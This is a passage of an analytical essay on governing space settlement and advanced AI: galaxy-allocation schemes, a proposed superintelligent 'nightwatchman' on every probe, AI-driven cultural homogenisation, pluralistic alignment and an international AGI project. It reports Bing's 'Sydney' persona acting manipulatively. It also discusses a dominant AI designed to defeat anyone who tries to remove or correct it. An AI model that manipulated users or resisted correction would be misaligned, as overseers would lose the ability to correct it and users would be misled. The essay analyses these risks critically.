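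The attacker could save fuel by travelling more slowly. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would need less than 3 tonnes for each tonne that arrived, but the trip from even the nearest star would take 42 years. The defenders could use the output of a whole star system to prepare, while the fleet would have only what it carried, and its engines would be visible as it braked.

These arguments apply to conquest. Destruction takes fewer resources because a projectile doesn't need to brake. One kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 million tonnes of TNT. A target's warning time grows with distance because light from the launch travels slightly faster than the projectile. If the projectile left our solar system at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a target near Proxima Centauri would have about two weeks' warning and a target in Andromeda would have about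 25,000 years.

Defenders could spread their people among many moving habitats and hide weapons for retaliation. But the most efficient way to use a star's energy may be to build enormous structures around it, and these couldn't dodge an attack. A polity could give up such structures for safety, but it would be poorer. If it kept them, it might obey a neighbour who threatened to destroy them, and that neighbour would gain control without invading. Defence dominance therefore protects self-government only if it also covers such threats.

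Military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage even in the space near Earth. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour the attacker. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief in offence dominance a misperception that pushes states into self-defeating policies. Satellites are fragile and close to their enemies, so neither argument applies directly to stars. But specialists disagree about a region where armed forces have operated for decades, so nobody should be very confident about wars between galaxies.

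### Who gets space first

If defence dominance holds, it will protect whoever already occupies a territory, so the first division of space would be very hard to change, and a polity that arrived late would find no territory left to claim. In *Space races: settling the universe fast*, Anders Sandberg concludes that when two groups race to settle the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also finds that it is better to expand slowly nearby at first, then use the resources gained there to go far at high speed. The contest would therefore probably take place in the solar system.

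Small polities would therefore do best to secure their shares before anyone left, while larger states still needed their cooperation. The law on such shares is unfinished. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory, but governments disagree about what it means for companies that mine or build there. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space works by consensus, so one state can hold up an agreement. On 24 September 2026, the committee held the first of six meetings planned between its regular sessions (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*).

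Six weeks later, President Trump issued a proclamation that opened the solar system to "a permanent presence by American citizens". Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that the proclamation asserts a right to settle under American law. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with the treaty than public ones. If so, companies could take much of what the treaty bars states from taking, and countries without space companies would get little.

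The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes a wider distribution. In this scenario, which the project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The space plan appears in a supplement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team left space out of the main text because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

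Under the plan, people would receive claims to space resources, which they could keep or sell. Spacecraft that left soon could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies, or two or three for each living person if divided equally. Members of a small religion or a minority nation could pool their claims and have more room than any empire has had. Universal rights would include bans on slavery and torture. The supplement concedes that advanced AI might need to do a lot of thinking to work out exactly what those bans cover.

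Critics object that letting people sell their claims to galaxies would make inequality permanent. In the scenario's epilogue, rich people buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth just before AGI carries over into the division of the universe. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled much of industry. In space, someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much energy as someone with one, and might be able to live a thousand times as long.

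A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell, because buyers on Earth wouldn't have enough money to tempt more than a small minority. The supplement also discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a gradual release, with a tenth of the resources distributed immediately, a tenth after a century and another tenth after a thousand years. A complete ban on sales would prevent a few people from buying nearly everything, but it would also reduce diversity, because a person who cared only about the Milky Way couldn't trade a distant galaxy to a community that badly wanted one. Allowing leases and sales among members of the same polity might be a reasonable compromise, if anyone could enforce the distinction.

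The same discussion considers what owners would do with their galaxies. One reader is reluctant to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replies that the alternative is a war over whose values will spread, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most others. The second reader adds that dogmatic settlers would probably change within a few thousand years. But a believer could tell an AI to keep him faithful, and others might copy him to prove their own loyalty. Rules against slavery and torture would not prevent that. One suggestion is to forbid permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. This would leave the adults free to bind themselves but would do little for children born afterwards.

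All this assumes that property rights will still be respected. *On owning galaxies* attributes the idea that people will soon trade company shares for galaxies to a lack of imagination about superintelligence. A claim to a galaxy is worth only as much as the strongest power's willingness to respect it, and any court that could enforce the claim would usually be very far from its owner.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

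Forethought's August 2026 essay proposes sending a court with the settlers. It takes its name from the "nightwatchman state", another term for Nozick's minimal state. The essay assumes that defence dominance holds and that each star system can govern itself without fear of its neighbours. It argues that even then, one rogue system could harm all the others in three ways.

- It could race for resources. If ownership went to whoever arrived first, settlers might burn much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster, and the future would belong to those who cared most about grabbing things.
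- It could endanger the whole universe. For example, it might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Forethought cites an estimate by the researcher Damon Binder of about 25 per cent that an advanced civilisation could do it deliberately.
- It could create suffering on an astronomical scale, many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and defence dominance would prevent others from stopping it.

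With enough star systems, even rare disasters become likely. If people settled 100 billion systems and each had a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, about 100 of them would. To keep the chance of even one disaster below 1 per cent, each system's risk would have to be less than 1 in 10 trillion over its entire history. Punishment afterwards would be useless against a disaster that spreads at the speed of light.

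Forethought also thinks that independent systems would miss out on good bargains. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in Andromeda, agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one running hedonium, so Earl can't tell whether Andy is keeping his side of the bargain. If Earl somehow learns that Andy has cheated, the news will be about 2 million years old, and Earl will have been running hedonium all that time. He may need even longer to warn Andy's other trading partners.

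Forethought takes the proposed remedy from a passing remark in the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would secure a decisive strategic advantage over the colony on arrival. It would monitor industrial growth and how people used their computers, prevent anyone from building an AI that could defeat it, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board. Since every colony would descend from a probe with a nightwatchman, none would be outside the system.

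A nightwatchman's code would require people to respect property rights, and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. People could also ask it to enforce contracts. For example, if Andy agreed to run copies of Earl and Earl agreed to make hedonium, one nightwatchman could check on Andy and another on Earl. It might also collect taxes for shared projects. Everything else would be up to the inhabitants. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a similar guard for countries on Earth. It would block or audit rival superintelligences, and keep improving itself so that it could safely allow others to build better AI.

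The nightwatchman would be a dominant AI system, but no central ruler could give it new orders, and each polity could choose its own laws, language and religion. However, the three rules don't include a right to leave. A tyrant could oppress a few million people without breaking the rules, and the nightwatchman would stop neighbours from invading to free them. Adding the universal rights from *AI 2040* would help, but it would require a longer code and closer inspection of how people live.

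Forethought itself raises several objections to the scheme, the most basic being that it is a form of lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to amend could end moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to amend would let rogues get round it. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities could send out updates, perhaps after everyone had voted, but distance makes this difficult. If officials counted the votes at the centre of the Milky Way, the furthest voters would wait roughly 100,000 years for the result. As the universe expands, some settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. For most colonies, the code on the probe would be permanent, so Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before any probes leave.

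Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw, so one bug could affect every settled star system. Using different designs would limit the damage, but it would also make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With ten designs, there is almost no chance that all are flawed, but about a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. Ten designs are better if the flaw would make a nightwatchman oppress its own colony, since most colonies would escape. But if the flaw would let someone trigger vacuum decay, one failure would be enough to destroy everybody, so a single design is better.

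The nightwatchmen would also need to watch people closely, perhaps at every large industrial site. Forethought accepts that this would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom and privacy. It suggests strict surveillance for the worst dangers and looser surveillance for offenses such as unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but that would leave nobody to prevent suffering. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea if engineers couldn't guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Nobody can guarantee that today, and a mistake would be nearly impossible to correct because a nightwatchman is meant to defeat anyone who tries to remove it.

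### Whether to settle space at all

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should give up colonising space for the foreseeable future and use space to protect the Earth. He agrees that settling other worlds would produce new ways of life, but he considers this dangerous. He expects that settlers on different worlds would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, until they felt little kinship with one another. They would have no common government, and they would have terrible weapons, because any society able to deflect asteroids could also direct one at a planet.

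Deudney's argument is strongest for planets that share a sun. Their inhabitants are close enough to quarrel over the same resources, and a planet can't move out of an asteroid's way. The defence dominance that might protect distant stars would protect these planets much less. His argument is weaker for societies around stars hundreds of light years apart, which would have less to fight over, but settlers who reached those stars would probably have come from a solar system that was already crowded and armed.

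In *Interplanetary federalism* (2015), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford treated the risk of war as a reason for better institutions and proposed a federation that would keep the peace in the solar system and leave colonies to run most of their own affairs. Communication delays would not prevent this, since radio signals reach every planet within hours. But a federation has to be stronger than its members to stop a war between them, so a Martian colony would face the same problem as a small country under a world government, which is how to stop the centre from taking more power. The colony might face this problem sooner, because people in a sealed habitat depend on someone else for air. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned that control of the oxygen supply could make tyranny unusually easy.

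Crawford and Deudney also differ over timing. A federation that existed before the first colonies could set the terms on which they grew. If the colonies came first, they would have to give up weapons and territory they already held, which states on Earth have refused to do. Crawford's proposal therefore answers Deudney best if governments are willing to build the institutions before expanding into space, but Moon bases are already being prepared without those institutions in place.

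Another astrobiologist, Jacob Haqq-Misra, would make Mars independent from the start. In *Sovereign Mars* (2022), he makes the instrumental case for diversity, arguing that settlers free of Earth's governments might develop new values that everyone could learn from. Under the terms he proposed in an earlier article, settlers would give up their Earth citizenship, and Martians alone would decide how to use Martian land. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth could not interfere in Martian politics or trade, and anything they sent to Mars would belong to Mars. Scientists from Earth could visit as long as they did not disrupt life there.

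Existing law would tie a Martian settlement to states on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty stops any state from owning land on Mars, but it also makes each state responsible for what its citizens and companies do in space, and lets the state that registered a spacecraft keep jurisdiction over the craft and its crew. If a settlement began with American ships, its buildings would be under American law even though nobody owned the land beneath them. States would have to amend the treaty, or agree to waive those powers, before Martians could legally govern themselves.

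Settlers would need someone to pay for the first ships. Investors have little reason to fund a colony that will owe them nothing, and a government that funded one might later regret promising to ask for nothing in return. For decades, the settlers would probably depend on Earth for medicines, computer chips and spare parts. A government that wanted to control them could wait for something important to break, then set conditions for sending a replacement.

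## How a shared AI could make cultures more alike without coercion

If people in every polity used the same AI to write wedding speeches, teach their children history and keep them company, their values might converge even while every treaty between the polities held. Treaties restrain governments and armies, but they don't affect these everyday uses. A Martian colony could own its land and make its own laws while its people asked the same AI as everyone on Earth how to raise their children. Walzer thought a world state would make its members more alike by applying one code of rights everywhere, and a shared AI could also make people more alike simply because they liked using it.

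### How people could gradually lose control of their culture

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence over their own societies without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described how this could happen in the economy, the state and culture. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural part.

The argument starts from the claim that people copy beliefs and practices from each other, and that those that ruin their followers tend to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now has a handful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that criticises other parts of the argument, agrees that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, which requires keeping them alive.

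The next premise is that AI can take over making culture. Sahoo describes AI systems producing songs and stories, choosing which ones reach an audience, and replacing people as friends, mentors and debate partners. The printing press changed how ideas spread, but people still wrote the books and argued about them.

Once machines do the work that keeps a society fed, a culture no longer needs productive people to spread. Harmful ideas could last because AI systems keep repeating them, and could change too quickly for societies to learn to resist them. AI output also becomes training data for later AI. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile, manipulative persona known as Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and Sahoo reports that researchers could then easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour.

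The last premise is that people wouldn't notice what their culture had lost, because culture shapes the standards they judge it by. A generation brought up with AI companions might feel that it had lost nothing. Taken strictly, the premise goes too far, since even people's contentment would count as evidence of the problem. People often notice cultural loss. The Cherokee, for example, know roughly how few first-language speakers remain. The premise is more plausible for values, which are harder to count than speakers.

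*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these paths still depend on misaligned AI, and finds them much less worrying than AI that seeks power. Whether this objection is right depends on what alignment covers. Suppose an AI does exactly what each parent on an island asks, and each asks for bedtime stories in English because more stories are available in English. The island's language could die out even though every parent hoped it would survive. An AI aligned with each user separately would do nothing to prevent this.

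*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would remain economically necessary, and the most alarming step in their argument would fail. But AI might still make cultures more alike, because even a model from 2024 affected how people wrote.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

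For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in one country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept each one with a keystroke.

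The researchers converted each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 when people wrote alone and 0.54 when they used AI. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. AI also made people write more like their compatriots, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States.

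With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of Americans writing alone, while Americans' writing moved only 0.12 closer to that of Indians writing alone. A simple classifier could identify the writer's country 90.6 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with it. On the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, not far above guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

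Some of the changes are easy to see in the essays. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while essays written with AI tended to dwell on sweets, gifts and happy gatherings. There is less evidence that AI changed what people liked. Among Indian participants, 13 of the 24 writing alone chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 using AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

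The study's statistical tests make its results look more certain than they are, because the main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them. Still, the similarity scores, the classifier and the essays themselves all support the same conclusion.

### Whether rival models would give people different answers

Competition between AI companies might protect diversity if their models differed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to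 a river.

These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. They picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models seem to converge, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

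Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the original answers about time used a river metaphor. When they tested 15 more recent models with a slightly different wording of the request, 80.5 per cent of the answers did. Across 12 topics, the newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805, so they don't appear to be much more varied.

Neither study had a human comparison group. People have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses they received.

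They also tested whether different instructions would make the answers more varied. When they asked for startling imagery, or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A company could add such instructions for every user, so some of the sameness in AI answers depends on product design.

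### Whose values current models express

Early studies found that AI models' opinions resembled those of Americans and other people in English-speaking or Protestant European countries. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested whether four 2026 models could do better. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people would answer questions from the World Values Survey, which has run for decades. They then plotted the estimates and the real results for 40 countries on a map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

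When the question named a country, the models' answers were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest survey result on this map. When the question named no country, their answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's result. Giving the world average, at the centre of the map, would have been more accurate, because the average country is 0.40 units from it. Current models can therefore represent many national cultures fairly well on request, but their default answers fit most of them poorly. Someone asking for advice about her father may not think to mention where she lives, and would then get the default.

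The models' picture of each country was also out of date. On average, it best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models showed only 45 to 68 per cent of the change. In the six countries that had reversed direction, the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. Four of the five countries they placed least accurately were in East and South-East Asia.

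An AI adapted to a polity's culture might make it harder for people there to leave old values behind, even if nobody intends to preserve them. If a country has recently changed its mind about divorce, for example, the AI may keep giving advice based on the older view.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means training AI to represent or serve several conflicting sets of values instead of one. Developers commonly train a model to maximise a single score derived from people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, a model gets the best score by always giving the first. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that training on a single score pushes models towards an artificial middle, and they cite research that found ChatGPT's cultural profile matches no real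 population.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism in AI systems. Under Overton pluralism, an AI presents the range of reasonable views on a question. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Suppose a woman on a small island asks an AI where her frail 82-year-old father should live. The islanders defend four answers: with one of his children, in his own home with a paid carer, in a care home, or with neighbours who take turns.

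An Overton answer would explain all four. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. Measuring coverage alone would reward an AI for padding its answer with extra views. If the AI lists three of the islanders' four views and adds two that nobody there holds, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5.

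To steer the AI, the woman might say that her family follows the older islanders' customs. The AI should then reason as those islanders would, perhaps by helping her divide the costs with her brothers. To check this, researchers would have to ask older islanders what they think. Suppose 80 per cent of them say the father should live with one of his children. Without steering, the AI recommends this 40 per cent of the time. When told to answer as an older islander, it recommends this every time. Its error has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, but its answers now leave out the view of the fifth of older islanders who disagree. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a group's name by exaggerating what makes the group different.

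For a distributional answer, the AI's recommendations should match the islanders' views in the proportions in which they hold them.

| Where the father should live | Islanders | AI |
|---|---|---|
| With one of his children | 60% | 65% |
| At home with a paid carer | 25% | 25% |
| In a care home | 10% | 10% |
| With neighbours in turn | 5% | 0% |

A common measure of the gap, total variation distance, adds up the differences and halves the result:

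½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05.

This is a small error, but one of the island's traditions has disappeared from the answers.

An AI can also match the overall figure while making much larger errors about the groups within it. Suppose half the islanders are old and half are young, and 80 per cent of the old and 40 per cent of the young want the father to live with one of his children. An AI that swapped the two figures would still get the overall 60 per cent right, but it would be wrong by 40 points about each group.

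These approaches suit different purposes. A distributional AI might help a government estimate public opinion, but the woman would gain little from a recommendation picked at random in proportion to its popularity. A steerable AI would help her live by her family's values, though it might never give her a reason to question them. An Overton answer would best equip her to revise her values, since she would hear what other islanders think.

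### How well current methods work

Overton pluralism has received the least attention of the three. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both a pluralistic goal and the people whose views defined success. Only four of these addressed Overton pluralism, and none checked whether an AI covered the range of views within a particular country or social group. A small polity would therefore have little evidence about whether an AI could represent its internal debates.

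Training can improve Overton answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to give them covered more views, and covered them more accurately, than a model only told to include several. The trained model also beat Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several specialised models. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that adding one group's view may lower another group's approval of the answer. Some islanders, for example, might resent an AI that treated care homes as a respectable option. The paper also notes that longer answers are harder to read.

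Daryani and colleagues found that steering works well for broad national averages, but it works less well for differences within and between populations. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared methods for simulating national populations with AI, using 36 combinations of country and model. One method made countries too distinctive in 33 combinations, and another made them too similar in 33. The most successful method stayed within the range of the human data in 20.

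Training models to follow instructions may cause part of the problem. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that models with this training struggle to pick up a perspective from examples. In all ten comparisons using Gemma and Qwen models, this training also made the models' probabilities for different answers less accurate. The paper's own training method produced better probabilities in most cases, but usually only matched the original models' ability to adopt a perspective.

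*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) finds that as models became better aligned with a culture, they consistently represented it less diversely, moving towards the majority's preferences and overlooking marginalised groups. A national AI could therefore make a country's minority cultures more like the majority's, much as people fear a global AI would make countries more like each other.

### Who chooses the categories

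An AI could offer many answers and still impose one way of understanding the question. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) calls this "ontological flattening". It happens when developers turn a contested local idea into a fixed technical category, treat the category as neutral, and give the people affected no real way to challenge it.

The question about the frail father assumes that he needs a place to live and someone to look after him. In some families he might still lead the prayers, teach the grandchildren and decide when to sell a field. Asking where he should live could make as little sense to them as asking where the head of a company should live. Even if the AI answered from twenty perspectives, every answer might treat him as a problem to solve.

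Categories can narrow even when a community helps choose them. Mushkani describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped train an AI that makes pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The team collected 37,710 comparisons between pictures and used majority votes to decide which picture the AI should learn from. People preferred the resulting pictures more often than the original model's. But *LIVS* (2025), the project's paper, reports that about half the comparisons were neutral. A neutral vote might mean that two pictures were equally good, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that people disagreed, and training on simple preferences loses these distinctions.

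Even familiar ethical terms mean different things in different places. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts in 10 countries, who often understood privacy as belonging to a group, and fairness as equal access and representation instead of equal outcomes. The sample is far too small to show what whole countries think, but it does show that two polities could sign the same privacy rule and expect an AI to do different things.

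Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify. He judges a system by whether its developers limit its scope, explain their categories, record dissent, and let the people affected demand changes. He wants communities to have defined powers, such as the right to pause a release or to receive an answer from a named official, because consultation alone can leave every decision with the developer. He presents this as a preliminary framework, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better results.

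Sahoo proposes permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples. The assemblies would set binding rules for cultural uses of AI, and new kinds of product would need approval before release. Communities could opt out of rules that conflicted with their values and forbid companies to train AI on their cultural material.

Governments would also track a cultural index, a weighted average of four scores: how far people still make culture, how far they choose what spreads, how far they talk to one another, and how diverse AI's output is. With equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 would average 0.7, which could hide that people now talked mostly to machines. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any one score falls sharply.

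A community that used its right to withhold its stories from AI training would control them better, but the AI might then rely on outsiders' accounts when the community's children ask about them. Somebody would also have to decide who speaks for the community, and elders and dissenters may disagree about which customs represent it. A polity of 2,000 people might not have enough volunteers to review every new product. Under a dominant AI system, the assemblies' rules would be binding only if the system accepted them.

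### How AI could strengthen small cultures

Small languages lose ground partly because their speakers need a bigger one for work and study. With reliable translation, an engineer in the Faroe Islands could read foreign manuals and write to foreign customers in Faroese. Her children could study subjects that have no Faroese textbook. They could also watch the world's films in Faroese, so the language might survive better than local stories would.

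AI could also help to revive languages. Cherokee has too few first-language speakers to give every learner a regular conversation partner, and an AI tutor could fill some of that gap. But a language also needs a community that uses it. Hebrew became an everyday language again in the late 19th and early 20th centuries because families and schools used it with children. An AI tutor would help much more if it prepared learners to speak to one another than if they spoke only to it.

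Locally adapted models might give a community more control than a global model would. *LKValues* (2026), for example, attempts to align models with Sri Lankan values. Such a model would still have to choose among the values of Sinhalese, Tamil and Muslim Sri Lankans, and the trade-off in *Aligned but Flattened* suggests that the majority might benefit most. The smallest cultures may also get the worst models. Daryani and colleagues cite studies in which models matched a country's values more closely when its languages were well represented in the training data.

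The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed saw opportunities for learning, access to services and local innovation when AI fits a community's needs. One expert from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet. A wealthy small polity such as Åland could probably pay for an AI that suited it, but a poor one might have to use whatever the rest of the world used.

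### From twelve minutes to several generations

Indian participants who had AI suggestions in the writing experiment spent about three minutes on each piece, or twelve minutes in all. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the suggestions changed their writing. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether they wrote differently the next day or thought differently about family or religion. The studies of AI models are even less direct evidence of cultural change, since they measure what models produce and not what people do with it.

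A simple calculation shows why a short-term effect can't settle the long-term question. Let *G* be the cultural distance between two polities. In each generation, a shared AI removes a fraction *a* of that distance, while local invention adds a new amount, *v*. Then

Gₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)Gₜ + v.

Suppose the distance between polities starts at 100 and AI removes 10 per cent of it in each generation. If nobody invents anything new, the distance falls to 35 after ten generations and eventually to almost nothing. If local invention adds 5 in each generation, the distance settles at 50. If it adds 10, the distance stays at 100. All three outcomes are therefore possible even if we know *a*, the share AI removes, exactly. Sahoo worries mainly about *v*, the amount invention adds, because people who leave the making of culture to AI may stop inventing their own ways of life.

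So far, people seem to have invented enough new differences to keep cultures from becoming alike. Daryani and colleagues cite survey research showing that national values have diverged over the past four decades, while satellite television and the internet reached much of the world. This is good evidence that shared media need not produce shared values. It is weaker evidence about AI, which can write a eulogy or answer a child's questions about God, as a television programme can't.

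Researchers could get better evidence by following whole schools or villages for years and randomly choosing which ones receive an AI tutor or companion first. They would also need to know how people wrote and argued before exposure to AI. That baseline is getting harder to collect, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they looked for human-written metaphors.

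## Sharing control of one system, or keeping several

Cultures might converge around a shared AI without anyone intending it, but a dominant AI system would also make deliberate decisions, guided by somebody's values. To keep one party from imposing its values on everyone, governments could share control of the system, or they could try to ensure that several systems exist and that none can overrule the rest.

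### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first AGI project might become a world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they prefer that governments run the project rather than a company, because corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power and a company's AGI might obey its chief executive. They also prefer several governments to one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They claim only that the prospect of a world government makes government control and shared control more desirable, not that either is best all things considered.

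MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial recommendation is to admit only democracies at first. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power to include every country, and fear that pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone. They also think the benefit of including everyone is fairly small. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

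The argument from numbers depends on each extra person adding about as much diversity as the last. But in Forethought's own model of moral diversity, 10,000 powerholders who belong to 100 like-minded blocs count as only 100. A coalition of rich democracies could represent hundreds of millions of people and still leave out most of the world's religions and political traditions.

### What a vote would be worth

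Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought calls this unjust to most of humanity but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control. It leaves Taiwan off the list to make China more likely to join later.

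Votes would follow ownership, except that companies and individuals could invest without voting.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to later members and investors | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agreed, the rest of the world could not block anything. Forethought argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day,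 would bring most of the benefits of an international project.

Half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and half according to population. Bhutan would receive about 0.026 per cent of the total, roughly nine times its present share of world output. But a seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so Bhutan would have no say in the board's decisions.

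MacAskill and Hadshar reject equal votes for countries because about 100 smaller states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They reject equal votes for people because AI could make very rapid population growth possible, for example through digital citizens. If two countries began with the same population and one then doubled its own every year, it would have 99.9 per cent of the votes after ten years. Fixed shares of the vote would prevent this, but each person in the larger country would then have about a thousandth of the influence of a person in the smaller one. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it. Fixed shares would give a small polity some protection against a neighbour that multiplies its citizens to win votes, but the polity's own share could still be very small.

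### Promises to countries outside the project

Countries might steal the project's model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres if they fear a world government. The draft treaty therefore offers benefits to non-member countries if they stop training frontier models. They would get a share of the profits and cheap but restricted access to the AI, and could trade in products made with it. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate non-members' sovereignty.

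In return, outsiders would give up the means of building their own AI, which they could not easily recover if the promise failed. A country that trained a large model without permission or attacked a member would lose its good standing, and with it both its trade in AI and the promise to respect its sovereignty. The members would decide whether a country had done either. A polity that wanted nothing to do with AI would be fairly safe, because refusing to use it breaks none of these rules, but one that wanted an AI trained on its own values might have to ask the project's permission.

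These terms would protect outsiders better if the promise of sovereignty did not depend on good standing. Members could still punish a violation by withholding trade, and an independent court could decide whether a violation had occurred. The court would face the same difficulty as any treaty with a dominant power, but members would no longer rule on their own disputes.

### What happened when Intelsat's first terms ran out

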